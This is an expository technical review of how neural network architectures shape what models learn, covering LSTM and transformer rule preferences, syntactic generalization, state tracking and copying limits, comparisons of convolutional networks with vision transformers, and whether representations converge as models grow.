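Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained small networks on 1 to 76 examples. For each competing rule, they measured the prequential code length of the outputs it would give on new inputs, and they took the rule with the shortest code length as the learner's preference. They also counted how many of 100 runs, each with a different random seed, followed a rule without error.

The study compared an LSTM without attention, an LSTM with attention, a convolutional network with a kernel three symbols wide, and a transformer. Each had a one-layer encoder for the input and a one-layer decoder for the output. The convolutional network also contained an attention layer, so it was not purely convolutional. All four used the same optimizer, training length and dropout rate. Dropout switched off a random half of the network's units at each training step.

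- In the counting task, the only training example turns 40 a's into 40 b's. Given 45 a's, a learner that counts produces 45 b's, and one that memorizes produces 40.
- In the arithmetic task, the only example turns 20 a's into 40 b's. Given 23 a's, adding 20 gives 43 b's, doubling gives 46, and memorizing gives 40.
- In the nesting task, each of the four examples has one symbol between two groups of four, as in aaaabaaaa, and that symbol is the correct output. A hierarchical rule picks the middle symbol and a linear rule picks the fifth. For aabaa, the first gives b and the second gives a.
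- In the composition task, each of 40 input symbols has its own output symbol, and the word "thrice" in front triples the output. The learner trains on all 40 symbols alone and on 36 of them with "thrice". For the other four, it can apply "thrice" or ignore it.

The table gives the code lengths in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Task and rule | LSTM without attention | LSTM with attention | Convolutional | Transformer |
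|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting: count | 0.01 | 7.84 | 660.73 | 116.34 |
| Counting: memorize | 97.51 | 121.48 | 0.02 | 11.10 |
| Arithmetic: add 20 | 25.42 | 30.26 | 318.12 | 38.77 |
| Arithmetic: double | 0.31 | 1.40 | 346.19 | 50.64 |
| Arithmetic: memorize | 57.32 | 58.84 | 0.00 | 3.50 |
| Nesting: middle symbol | 31.04 | 26.32 | 202.64 | 4.84 |
| Nesting: fifth symbol | 61.84 | 57.20 | 0.00 | 35.04 |
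| Composition: apply "thrice" | 42.65 | 62.34 | 1.44 | 147.83 |
| Composition: ignore "thrice" | 38.55 | 70.92 | 49.92 | 6.36 |

Every LSTM without attention counted perfectly, while at least 97% of the convolutional networks and transformers memorized. In the arithmetic task, 94% of the LSTMs without attention doubled, and all the convolutional networks and transformers memorized. In the nesting task, every convolutional network followed the linear rule and 69% of the transformers followed the hierarchical one. Measured by code length, the LSTMs also favoured the hierarchical rule, but only 5% of runs without attention and 30% of runs with attention followed it perfectly.

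In the composition task, 75% of the convolutional networks applied "thrice" to all four new symbols, whereas the transformers' code lengths strongly favoured ignoring it. The share of transformers that ignored it without error is 82% in the main results but 0% in the appendix for the same setting. The code lengths are the same in both places, so they are safer evidence.

The LSTMs' inductive biases also depended on the training example. After training on an example that mapped 10 a's to 20 b's, 95% of the LSTMs without attention added 10 to the input length instead of doubling it. When the counting example had only 10 symbols, their code for memorizing was shorter than their code for counting (48.67 nats versus 88.27).

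Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested how robust the preferences were by varying the number of layers, the hidden size and the embedding size (the length of the list of numbers that represents each symbol). Only 3 of 136 settings reversed a preference. In one of these, transformers with a larger embedding favoured applying "thrice".

That count excludes dropout, which had a larger effect on LSTMs. When trained without dropout, the LSTM with no attention favoured memorizing over counting (16.52 nats versus 56.23). The convolutional networks and transformers kept their preferences at all three dropout rates tested. Architecture therefore accounts for much of the difference in these experiments, but the LSTM's tendency to count also depends on the training procedure.

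The transformer's preference for memorizing did not carry over to SCAN, a larger dataset that pairs commands with sequences of actions. The 14,670 training examples showed "jump" only on its own but other verbs in combinations. All the architectures had a shorter code for combining "jump" as the other verbs were combined than for treating it as a fixed response (7,300 versus 23,700 nats for the transformer). Even so, the transformers and LSTMs got fewer than 1% of the test commands exactly right, while the best convolutional network got 36%.

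### Which verb moves in a question

A similar choice between rules arises in syntax. To turn "The bird that can sing will leave" into a question, English speakers move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, giving "Will the bird that can sing leave?" A linear rule that moves the first auxiliary gives "Can the bird that sing will leave?" For "The bird will leave", both rules give the same question.

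In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained 100 networks of each design on 100,000 examples that fit both rules. They then tested the networks on questions for which the rules differ and checked which auxiliary came first in the output. The median LSTM put the main clause's auxiliary first in at most 5% of the questions, with or without attention. GRUs, a similar type of recurrent network, did so in 78% of the questions with one form of attention, 17% with another and 1% with none.

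A GRU keeps the values in its state between −1 and 1, while the corresponding values in an LSTM can keep growing. This makes it easier for an LSTM to count words, which is one way to track linear position. When McCoy and colleagues limited the LSTM's values, its hierarchical share rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its share from 78% to 54%. In another recurrent design, the share ranged from 17% to 90% across networks that differed only in their random seed.

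The GRU's 78% does not reflect a general preference for hierarchy. In a second task, networks changed verbs from the past to the present tense, and each verb could agree either with its subject, which is the hierarchical rule, or with the nearest noun. Every ordinary recurrent network overwhelmingly chose the nearest noun. Only a network whose connections followed each sentence's correct parse tree was hierarchical on both tasks, at 99% and 94%. With incorrect trees, its scores fell to 5% and 7%. The tree-based network and an ordinary GRU could both learn either rule from unambiguous training data, so their results on ambiguous data reflect a preference rather than a limit on what they can compute.

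Transformers followed linear rules even more often in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021). On the question task, the median transformer chose the main clause's auxiliary 0.03% of the time, compared with 32.9% for a GRU with attention. Transformers also followed linear rules when inserting "not" into sentences and when working out whom "himself" refers to. On the "himself" task, the median LSTM without attention followed the hierarchical rule 65.8% of the time.

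### Dropout or the training objective?

These results seem to conflict with those from the nesting task, in which transformers and LSTMs favoured the hierarchical rule. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the disagreement over LSTMs to dropout, saying that McCoy and colleagues used a low rate of 0.1. The evidence for this explanation is weak. McCoy and colleagues don't list a dropout rate in their training details. In Kharitonov and Chaabouni's tables, LSTMs trained without dropout had no significant preference for either rule, so removing dropout did not make them favour the linear one. Their transformers favoured the hierarchical rule at every dropout rate, so dropout can't explain Petty and Frank's result either.

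The tasks themselves may explain more. In the nesting task, a learner can get every hierarchical answer right by picking the least frequent symbol, regardless of order. This rule may be easy for a transformer to learn because attention itself ignores order, but it would not help with English questions.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found a larger effect from the training objective. The earlier syntax experiments used sequence-to-sequence training, which penalises only errors in the output sentence. Language modelling also penalises errors in predicting the words of the input sentence. Of the five objectives tested, only language modelling consistently led transformers to the hierarchical rule on all five tasks. On English questions, transformers trained this way averaged about 75% across five seeds, and some seeds reached 100%.

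One of the other objectives used the same kind of transformer as language modelling but ignored errors in predicting the input. Its best average on English questions was 60% across the sizes tested. Like transformers, GRUs generalized hierarchically on English questions after language modelling but not after sequence-to-sequence training.

Ahuja and colleagues explain this by how simply a grammar can describe the whole dataset. "Move the first auxiliary" is a shorter rule for choosing one word, but a language model has to predict every word, and a grammar built from reusable phrases may describe all of them more briefly. To test this, they compared hierarchical and linear grammars using a score that combines a grammar's simplicity with its fit to the data, much like a two-part code. Transformers tended to generalize hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar scored better, but did not in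 a case where the linear grammar scored better.

A network can also contain both rules. Partway through training, one transformer gave the hierarchical answer 30% of the time. Ahuja and colleagues switched off some of its attention heads (units that each compute separate attention weights) and found one subnetwork that gave that answer 100% of the time and another that never did. They could find both for most of training, even as the full network became more hierarchical. When they added 10,000 examples consistent only with the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find the subnetwork that followed the linear rule.

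Architecture therefore has a strong effect when a network learns from a few examples. In the question task, however, changing the training objective moved both GRUs and transformers from mostly linear to mostly hierarchical answers, so the linear results of the earlier studies are weaker evidence about architecture than they first seemed.

### Updating a state

Some differences come from what each architecture can compute efficiently. Suppose a text lists a series of swaps among five balls in a row. A recurrent network can store the current arrangement, one of 120 possible orders, and apply the same update after every swap. The order of the swaps matters. Starting from A, B, C, swapping the first two balls and then the last two gives B, C, A, while the reverse order gives C, A, B.

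A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions in parallel. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain that such a network cannot solve the swapping problem for lists of every length, unless a widely believed conjecture about the limits of parallel computation is false. They prove that the same limit applies to S4 and Mamba, two state-space models. These are recurrent networks with a linear update,

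h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t,

where x_t is the current input, h_t is the state, and A_t and B_t are matrices. In S4, A_t is the same at every step. In Mamba it can depend on the input but is diagonal, so each number in the state is updated separately from the others. In experiments, a simple recurrent network learned the swapping problem with a single layer, while transformers, S4 and Mamba failed with a fixed number of layers.

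We can't tell whether a network can track a state just from knowing that it is recurrent. The recurrent and convolutional categories also overlap, because S4 can be computed either as a step-by-step recurrence or as a convolution over the whole sequence.

Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, work out exactly which groups of reversible updates diagonal state-space models can track at finite precision. One layer cannot track any group in which the order of updates matters. A model with more layers can track such a group if it breaks down into stages, one per layer, within which order doesn't matter. The swaps of five balls do not break down this way, so adding layers doesn't help. Even when a solution existed, training often failed to find it.

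Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how many examples networks need to learn a state-tracking task when test sequences don't exceed the length of the training sequences. One task was to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. When the training examples included only the final answer, transformers failed in all but the easiest cases. LSTMs and state-space models with full, input-dependent matrices learned longer and harder versions from far fewer examples.

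Showing the intermediate steps helped, but the best format depended on the architecture. For the numbers 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and division by 5, the remainders of the running sum are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. Transformers did better when they produced these after the complete input, because they could then attend to their earlier results. In one setting with sequences of up to 20 numbers, they needed 1,700 examples in this format but 2 million when they had to give each remainder alongside its number. The recurrent networks did better with the second format, which matches how their state changes. The first format requires them to store the whole input before they start to answer.

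Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether training on one sequence length improved performance on others. It did for the recurrent networks, but for transformers the effect was negligible or even negative. Recurrent networks seem to learn one update that works for all lengths, while transformers seem to learn something closer to a separate solution for each.

### Looking back at the input

Copying reverses the ranking. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network with a fixed-size state cannot reliably copy random strings that contain more information than the state can hold. For example, 300 random letters from a 26-letter alphabet contain about 1,410 bits. A network whose state holds fewer than 1,409 bits must miscopy more than half of these strings, whatever its weights.

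A two-layer transformer can copy a string by lookup. It finds where the last few symbols it produced appear in the input and outputs the symbol that follows them. This works as long as that sequence occurs once in the input. The number of weights needed to copy random strings grows only with the logarithm of their length. The transformer still needs more working memory for longer inputs because it keeps all the earlier symbols available.

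In experiments with strings of up to 300 letters, transformers learned to copy from about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state network. LSTMs did not learn to copy strings of that length. When Jelassi and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on longer ones, Mamba's and the LSTM's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined more gradually. The transformers also failed when the strings contained long repeated sequences, which suggests that they had learned the lookup rule.

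State size may not fully explain Mamba's failures. Jelassi and colleagues point out that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each can store at least 2,000 tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary. So a network may have enough memory but not learn to use it for copying.

### Why parity is hard for attention

Computing parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) requires only a one-bit state that flips at every 1. But changing any single symbol changes the answer, which is a problem for attention because it averages over its inputs. If a layer gives equal weight to 1,000 symbols, changing one moves the average by only a thousandth.

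*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that transformers that fit highly sensitive functions, whose output often changes when one input symbol changes, must lie in very steep minima. In these minima, small changes to the weights cause large errors. As inputs got longer, the minima became steeper for parity but did not change significantly for majority, the task of deciding which symbol is more common. In majority, a single symbol rarely affects the answer.

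A steep minimum also has a long description under the variational code, because the weights must be specified more precisely. This is consistent with the failure of training in Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment.

These results show how a formal limit can become an inductive bias. A rule that needs many updates or precise weights may be hard to learn even on short inputs, where the architecture can express it. Formal limits cannot by themselves explain why a transformer memorizes after one 40-symbol example, because they apply to arbitrarily long inputs.

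### A preference that both architectures share

LSTMs and transformers also have a preference in common. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025) measures m-local entropy, which is how uncertain the next symbol is given only the m − 1 symbols before it. In an endless repetition of 01, one preceding symbol determines the next, so the 2-local entropy is zero. In an endless repetition of 0011, one preceding symbol leaves two equally likely continuations, so the 2-local entropy is 1 bit. Two preceding symbols determine the next, so the 3-local entropy is zero.

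Someya and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on altered natural-language texts and on artificial languages generated by simple probabilistic machines. Both architectures found languages with higher m-local entropy harder to learn. This is less surprising for LSTMs, since recurrence makes nearby context easier to use than distant context. The attention formula does not depend on distance, so a transformer's difficulty with distant context cannot come from that formula alone.

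### What holds in larger models

The difference in copying also appears in pretrained language models. Jelassi and colleagues gave transformers from the Pythia family and Mamba models of similar size a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. The Pythia models did much better, even though Mamba had lower loss on ordinary text. A model can therefore compress text better overall and still be worse at using a particular kind of regularity.

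Hybrid models combine the two mechanisms. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, compare a hybrid with 7 billion weights to Olmo 3 7B, a transformer with nearly the same size and training. In the hybrid, three quarters of the layers are recurrent and the rest use attention. The recurrent layers update a matrix S by

S_t = S_{t−1} α_t (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, the vectors k_t and v_t depend on the input, k_t has length 1, and α_t and β_t lie between 0 and 1. Suppose α_t and β_t are close to 1, v_t is zero, and k_t has 1/√2 and −1/√2 in its first two places and zeros elsewhere. The update then almost exactly swaps the first two columns of S, as the ball problem requires. Without the factor of 2, it would replace both columns with their average and lose track of which was which.

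The hybrid reached the transformer's final loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens. It matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with 49% fewer tokens. Other results after pretraining were mixed, with the hybrid scoring higher in mathematics (27.0 versus 23.3) but lower in programming (17.1 versus 19.6). After further training on selected data, it was ahead in all the main categories but slightly behind on two of four additional tests.

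On a test of retrieving information from long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and the transformer 70.9, after both models were extended to long inputs by the same method. At 4,000 tokens, the transformer led 95.8 to 92.8. The hybrid's recurrent layers replaced attention layers that could look back only 4,096 tokens, and it kept the layers with unrestricted attention. Its advantage on long texts is therefore consistent with the limits of purely recurrent networks on copying.

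Merrill and colleagues also prove that hybrids can solve some problems related to running computer code that neither type of layer can solve alone. They acknowledge that it isn't obvious why this should help on an exam like MMLU, but offer a theoretical argument that a more expressive architecture learns more efficiently even on unrelated tasks. Changing the architecture did help in the comparison, though not necessarily because of better state tracking.

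The early syntax results transfer less well to large language models, which train by predicting every token. Ahuja and colleagues found that both transformers and GRUs gave hierarchical answers when trained this way, so the linear preference that Petty and Frank reported is a poor guide to large language models. There is little evidence beyond small networks for the preferences formed from one to four examples.

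## Do convolutional networks and vision transformers learn the same features?

Convolutional networks and vision transformers (ViTs) share many simple features, such as contours and colours, and some features for object parts. They differ more in how they distribute features over their layers. A ViT can combine information from distant parts of an image in its first layer, while a convolutional network does so gradually. Some differences that researchers first attributed to architecture come from the training images or from how the network produces its final answer.

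In principle, convolutional networks and vision transformers can learn many of the same features. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* cites earlier work showing that a transformer with enough attention heads can learn convolutional filters. Whether training produces the same features in both is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how one compares the features.

### A similarity score for whole layers

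To compare two layers, researchers run the same images through both networks and record the activations in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per image and one column per unit. They then subtract each column's average from its entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed scoring the similarity of the two layers by centered kernel alignment (CKA). In its simplest form, this is

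CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the two layers agree on which images are alike, even if their individual units respond to different things.

CKA stays the same when the activations are rotated or reflected, which includes reordering the units, and when all units are scaled equally. It can change when some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues chose this because a score unaffected by every reversible linear change could not distinguish between layers that had at least as many independent units as there were images. Networks trained from different random weights also tend to share the directions in which activations vary most, so the amount of stretching is informative.

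A small example with four images shows what the score can miss. The images are a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Network A has one unit for shape (1 for a square, −1 for a circle) and one for colour (1 for red, −1 for blue). The table compares it with four versions of a network B.

| Units in network B | CKA with A | Best correlation between a unit in B and shape | Can a linear layer recover shape from B? |
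|---|---|---|---|
| shape; colour | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (shape + colour)/√2; (shape − colour)/√2 | 1 | 0.71 | yes |
| shape; 10 × colour | 0.71 | 1 | yes |
| colour only | 0.71 | 0 | no |

The last two versions have almost the same CKA, although one keeps all of A's information and the other loses all information about shape. Irrelevant units can lower the score much further. If B copied A's two units and added 1,000 others that varied as much but were uncorrelated with any other unit, its CKA with A would fall to about 0.04.

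### ResNets and ViTs, layer by layer

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) used CKA to compare two ResNets with four ViTs. Most of the networks were trained on the same private collection of 300 million labelled images, so differences in training data cannot explain the main results.

The lower and higher layers of a ViT were much more alike than those of a ResNet, whose layers fell into distinct stages. Roughly the lower half of the ResNet resembled the lowest quarter of the ViT. In one pair of models, about 60 ResNet layers corresponded to about 25 ViT layers, counting intermediate steps such as normalization as layers. The upper half of the ResNet resembled the next third of the ViT. The ViT's last third had no close counterpart in the ResNet.

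The mismatch in depth arises partly because attention can reach across the whole image at once. Raghu and colleagues measured the average distance between a patch and the patches that each attention head drew on. Even in the lowest layers, some heads drew on distant patches, while others drew on nearby ones. In the highest layers, all heads drew on the whole image.

They then compared different subsets of the attention heads in a ViT's first block with the lower layers of a ResNet. The most local heads were the most similar to the ResNet, and similarity fell steadily as the heads' average attention distance grew. The early features that the two architectures share are therefore mostly local, and the ViT's other early heads compute something that a ResNet's lower layers do not.

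The ViTs had to learn this local processing from data. When Raghu and colleagues trained the two larger ViTs only on the much smaller ImageNet, the early heads did not learn to focus on nearby patches, and the networks were much less accurate. More data made the early layers of these ViTs behave more like convolution.

Skip (residual) connections explain much of the similarity between a ViT's lower and higher layers. ResNets have them too, but in the ViTs the input carried past each layer was larger relative to what the layer added. Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs with the skip connections removed from a single block. The layers before that block had little similarity to those after it, and accuracy dropped by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network.

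The networks also differ in how much information about position their last layer keeps, but this depends on how they classify. In the last layer of a standard ViT, the activations for each patch still resembled that patch of the image more than others, while a ResNet kept much less information about position. A ResNet averages its activations over all positions before classifying, whereas a standard ViT classifies from an extra token called the class token. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT that averaged over positions instead, it also lost much of this information, so two networks with the same attention layers can have quite different final features.

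Raghu and colleagues compared ViTs trained on part of the 300 million images with ViTs trained on all of them. The lower layers were already very similar when the partly trained networks had seen only a small share of the images (3% according to the paper's text, 10% according to a caption). The higher layers needed much more data to become similar, especially in the larger network. For large ViTs, a linear classifier using features from the middle layers was about 30 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet if the network had trained on the 300 million images instead of on ImageNet alone.

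These networks are five years old, and most later ViTs use other training methods, but the difference in depth has appeared again. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) compares network layers with a representation of which objects tend to occur together. ViTs matched it well in layers 6 to 8, while ResNets reached a comparable level only in deeper layers and matched it less well overall. The paper suggests that attention's access to the whole image may explain this, but it did not test this by changing the attention layers.

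### Feeding one network's features to another

Model stitching directly tests whether one network can use another's features, whereas CKA measures whether two layers arrange images similarly. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) froze the weights of two networks, A and B, and trained a small layer to connect the first layers of B to the remaining layers of A. The stitching penalty is the error of the combined network minus the error of A. If it is zero or less, B's early layers are at least as useful to the rest of A as A's own.

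The connecting layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. For convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues used a 1-by-1 convolution, which can mix the features at one position but cannot move information between positions. Stitching can therefore detect a shuffle of positions inside a layer, which doesn't change CKA because it only reorders units. As a control, they replaced the lower layers with those of an untrained network. This gave a high penalty, particularly when they replaced many layers.

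Replacing layers of one network with those of another, known as stitching, raised error by at most 3 percentage points when the two had the same architecture but different random starting weights. Stitching networks trained with labels to networks trained without them raised error by at most 5 points. In one of these comparisons, between two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but stitching raised error by no more than 3 points.

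Early layers could even replace each other when the networks had learned different tasks. Bansal and colleagues trained a network only to tell animals from objects. They connected the first half of its layers to the rest of a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and these layers worked as well as the ten-class network's own.

None of these experiments connected a convolutional network to a ViT. Bansal and colleagues stitched a ViT only to another ViT, and they note that stitching different architectures is tricky because the result depends on the choice of connecting layer. They also found that CKA between two networks that differed only in their random starting weights was sometimes as low as 0. A low score between a ResNet and a ViT in the comparison by Raghu and colleagues therefore does not by itself show that the difference in architecture caused them to learn different features.

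Stitching experiments can mislead because their results can depend on how the connecting layer is trained. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected two large ViTs, DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP 2, trained on images with text. When they joined DINOv2's first two layers to the rest of SigLIP 2 and trained the connecting layer directly on a classification task, accuracy was 25.1%. When they first trained the connecting layer to reproduce SigLIP 2's final features, accuracy rose to 51.7%. At layer 22 of 24, the same change made much less difference (68.6% versus 71.8%).

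A failed stitch can reflect poor training of the connecting layer rather than incompatible features. Mai and colleagues suggest that early layers may also be more specific to each model's training. But when they inserted the same kind of connecting layer into each model alone, accuracy was lower than in the combined models at every position tested. The weak results for early layers are therefore poor evidence that the two models' early features differ.

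A successful stitch can also be misleading evidence that two networks learned the same features. Mai and colleagues cite *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), which found that training the connecting layer on the task can produce activations unlike the ones the receiving network normally gets. They also cite an argument that stitching may succeed because both networks sort images into similar clusters, not because their features have the same meaning.

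### Matching individual units

Dravid and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), looking for single units in different networks that respond to the same parts of the same images. They used three ResNet-50s and two ViTs, each trained on image classification, image-caption matching, or unlabeled images. They also used an image generator, which supplied 1,600 test images.

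They calculated how strongly each generator unit's activations correlated with those of each unit in the other networks, over all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. They then looked for generator units that had such a partner in all five networks and grouped near-duplicates.

This typically left around 50 shared concepts, including a person's head or hand, a fish, the colour red, contours and shading. The five networks differed in training objective as well as architecture, so these features do not depend on one particular combination of the two. Shared data could still explain some matches, because four of the five networks had trained on ImageNet.

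Each network has thousands of units, so finding fifty shared concepts shows that some features are shared but not that most are. The method also selects for agreement, because the most highly correlated pair of units between any two networks always counts as a mutual match, even if the networks are untrained. Requiring a match in all five networks is a much stricter test. When Dravid and colleagues adjusted the generator to reproduce 5,000 photographs, matching the shared units as well raised the quality of the copies from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels.

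Unit matching can miss a feature that one network stores in a single unit and another spreads over several. This is the case in the second row of the table above, where no unit in B corresponds to shape, although B contains the information. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, address this by learning one dictionary of features for several networks. An encoder turns the activations A_i of network i into a list Z with only a few nonzero entries, and a separate decoder D_j reconstructs the activations of each network j:

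Z = TopK(W_i(A_i − b_i)), Â_j = Z D_j.

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and W_i and b_i are learned weights. Each training step picks one network at random, encodes its activations, and penalizes errors in reconstructing the activations of all the networks. An entry of Z helps with this only if the networks have something in common.

Thasarathan and colleagues found shared features ranging from colours and curves to animal haunches and crowds of faces. Features shared by more of the networks tended to be more important for reconstructing the activations or for the networks' outputs. Some shared features appeared in the joint dictionary but not in dictionaries trained on one network at a time. This could be because joint training is more sensitive, or because its objective encourages merging features that are similar but not the same.

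All three networks in this study were ViTs, so it provides no direct evidence about convolution. One of them, DINOv2, had features that the other two lacked, which is evidence that training can produce different features within one architecture family. The vision examples in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) are of matching units in image-generating transformers and ViTs trained on captioned images, so they do not test convolution either.

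### Shared errors and shared blind spots

Two networks that rely on the same features should tend to misclassify the same images. Networks with high accuracy agree on most images anyway, so Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for chance agreement. If two networks have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and make errors independently, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong should be

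c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp), where c_obs is the share of images that two networks either both get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. Two networks that are each right 80% of the time should agree in this sense on 68% of images by chance. If they agree on 90%, κ is 0.69.

Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On line drawings, the most consistent pair was ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which differ in depth and in how their layers are connected, at 0.793. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, consistency was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the visual cortex. On the same images, consistency averaged 0.331 between pairs of people and was 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people.

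These networks had quite different wiring but made similar mistakes. All of them used convolution, and the 16 standard networks had trained on the same images, so the results cannot show whether convolution or the shared training data caused the agreement. The comparison included no ViTs. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar methods. Two sorting algorithms, for example, can give the same output by different steps.

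Metamers can be used to test which differences between images a network ignores. *MAME* defines them as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. In the earlier example, a red square and a red circle are metamers for the network that registers only colour, but not for network A. One can find a metamer for a trained network by starting from noise and adjusting the image until the network's activations at a chosen layer match those for a real photograph.

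A model metamer is an image generated to produce nearly the same activations in a network as a different, natural image. If a second network or a person cannot recognize the metamer, the first network ignores differences that matter to the other observer. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc et al., 2023) used this approach and found that artificial networks and biological systems ignore different things. Metamers can expose differences between networks that don't show up on ordinary photographs, because two features may always occur together in photographs, so a network that uses one gives the same answers as a network that uses the other.

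### Texture or shape?

Images with conflicting cues separate shape from texture, which normally occur together. If a picture has the outline of a chair but the surface of dog fur, the label a network gives it shows which cue the network relies on. Geirhos and coauthors reported in 2019 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. The architecture seemed a likely cause, since small kernels respond to local patterns. The title of another early paper, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, makes the preference sound like a property of the architecture.

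The same convolutional networks favour shape when they are trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which the original textures are replaced and no longer indicate the class. They can therefore learn to rely on shape when texture stops being useful, so architecture alone does not determine which they prefer.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced most of the preference for texture to data augmentation. A random crop, for example, can cut off most of an object's outline while leaving its texture intact, which makes texture a more reliable cue to the label than shape.

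The training objective seems to matter less. Bansal and colleagues cite work in which networks trained with and without labels relied on texture and shape to a similar degree and made similar errors. Architecture could still matter, since a ViT trained on the same crops might rely on texture and shape to a different degree. But a texture preference in one convolutional network is no longer good evidence that convolution caused it.

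### What remains when training is the same

Comparisons of features, like comparisons of accuracy, isolate the effect of architecture only if the networks share the same training images, augmentation and objective. It also helps to extract features in comparable ways. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) uses only networks trained on ImageNet and averages a ViT's activations over all patches to make them comparable with a convolutional network's pooled activations.

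The most thorough matched comparison used brain activity as a common reference. According to *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026), Conwell and colleagues (2024) varied architecture, training objective and training images separately. They measured how well each network's features predicted activity in the human ventral visual system, the part of the brain most involved in recognizing objects. With matched training, convolutional networks and ViTs predicted this activity about equally well. The objective and the training images affected the results more than the architecture did.

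Two networks can predict brain activity equally well while using different features, because each may capture a different part of that activity. An overall score can also hide differences between layers. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* says it is unclear whether convolutional networks and vision transformers diverge at particular stages of visual processing.

The evidence for shared features is strongest in the lowest layers, where local attention heads resemble convolution if the ViT was trained on enough data. Architecture also has its clearest effect in these layers, because other heads already use distant parts of the image. In the middle layers, both architectures represent parts of objects, but ViTs seem to need fewer layers to do so. The last layers differ most, but these differences are the hardest to attribute to architecture because they also depend on the training objective,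 the amount of data and the use of a class token.

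## Do representations converge across architectures as models grow?

Networks with different architectures learn many of the same features from the same data, but it is unclear whether they become more alike as they grow. The representations of more capable vision and language models match more closely on which inputs resemble each other. They match much less closely on exactly how similar those inputs are, and whether the overall match improves with size depends on how researchers measure it. Most of this evidence compares transformers with other transformers, so it is weak evidence about architecture.

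### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh et al. (2024) propose that neural networks are converging to a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, an image and its caption are two shadows of the same event.

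Their main measure is mutual nearest neighbours. Two networks process the same n inputs. For each input i, N_A(i) is the set of k other inputs that network A represents most similarly to it, and N_B(i) is the corresponding set for network B. The score is the average overlap between the two sets:

(1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

To compare a vision model with a language model, one gives the images to the first and their captions to the second.

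Suppose five pictures pass through networks that represent each picture as a single number. Network A represents the horse as 3, and its two nearest neighbours are the dog at 1 and the cat at 0. In network B, the horse's two nearest neighbours are the car and the dog, so only the dog matches. The table compares A with three other networks, using k = 2 neighbours. The last column gives CKA, the similarity score for whole layers from the previous section.

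| Network | Cat | Dog | Horse | Car | Truck | Mutual nearest neighbours with A | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 101 | 1 | 0.84 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.74 |

C is more similar to A than B is by mutual nearest neighbours, but B is more similar to A by CKA. C puts the vehicles far from the animals without changing any picture's neighbours, while B makes two small moves that change the neighbours of the horse and the car. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding in advance which differences count.

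The score also needs a baseline. Randomly relabelling one network's pictures would give an expected overlap of k/(n − 1), or 0.5 in this example, so D's score of 0.6 is little evidence of agreement.

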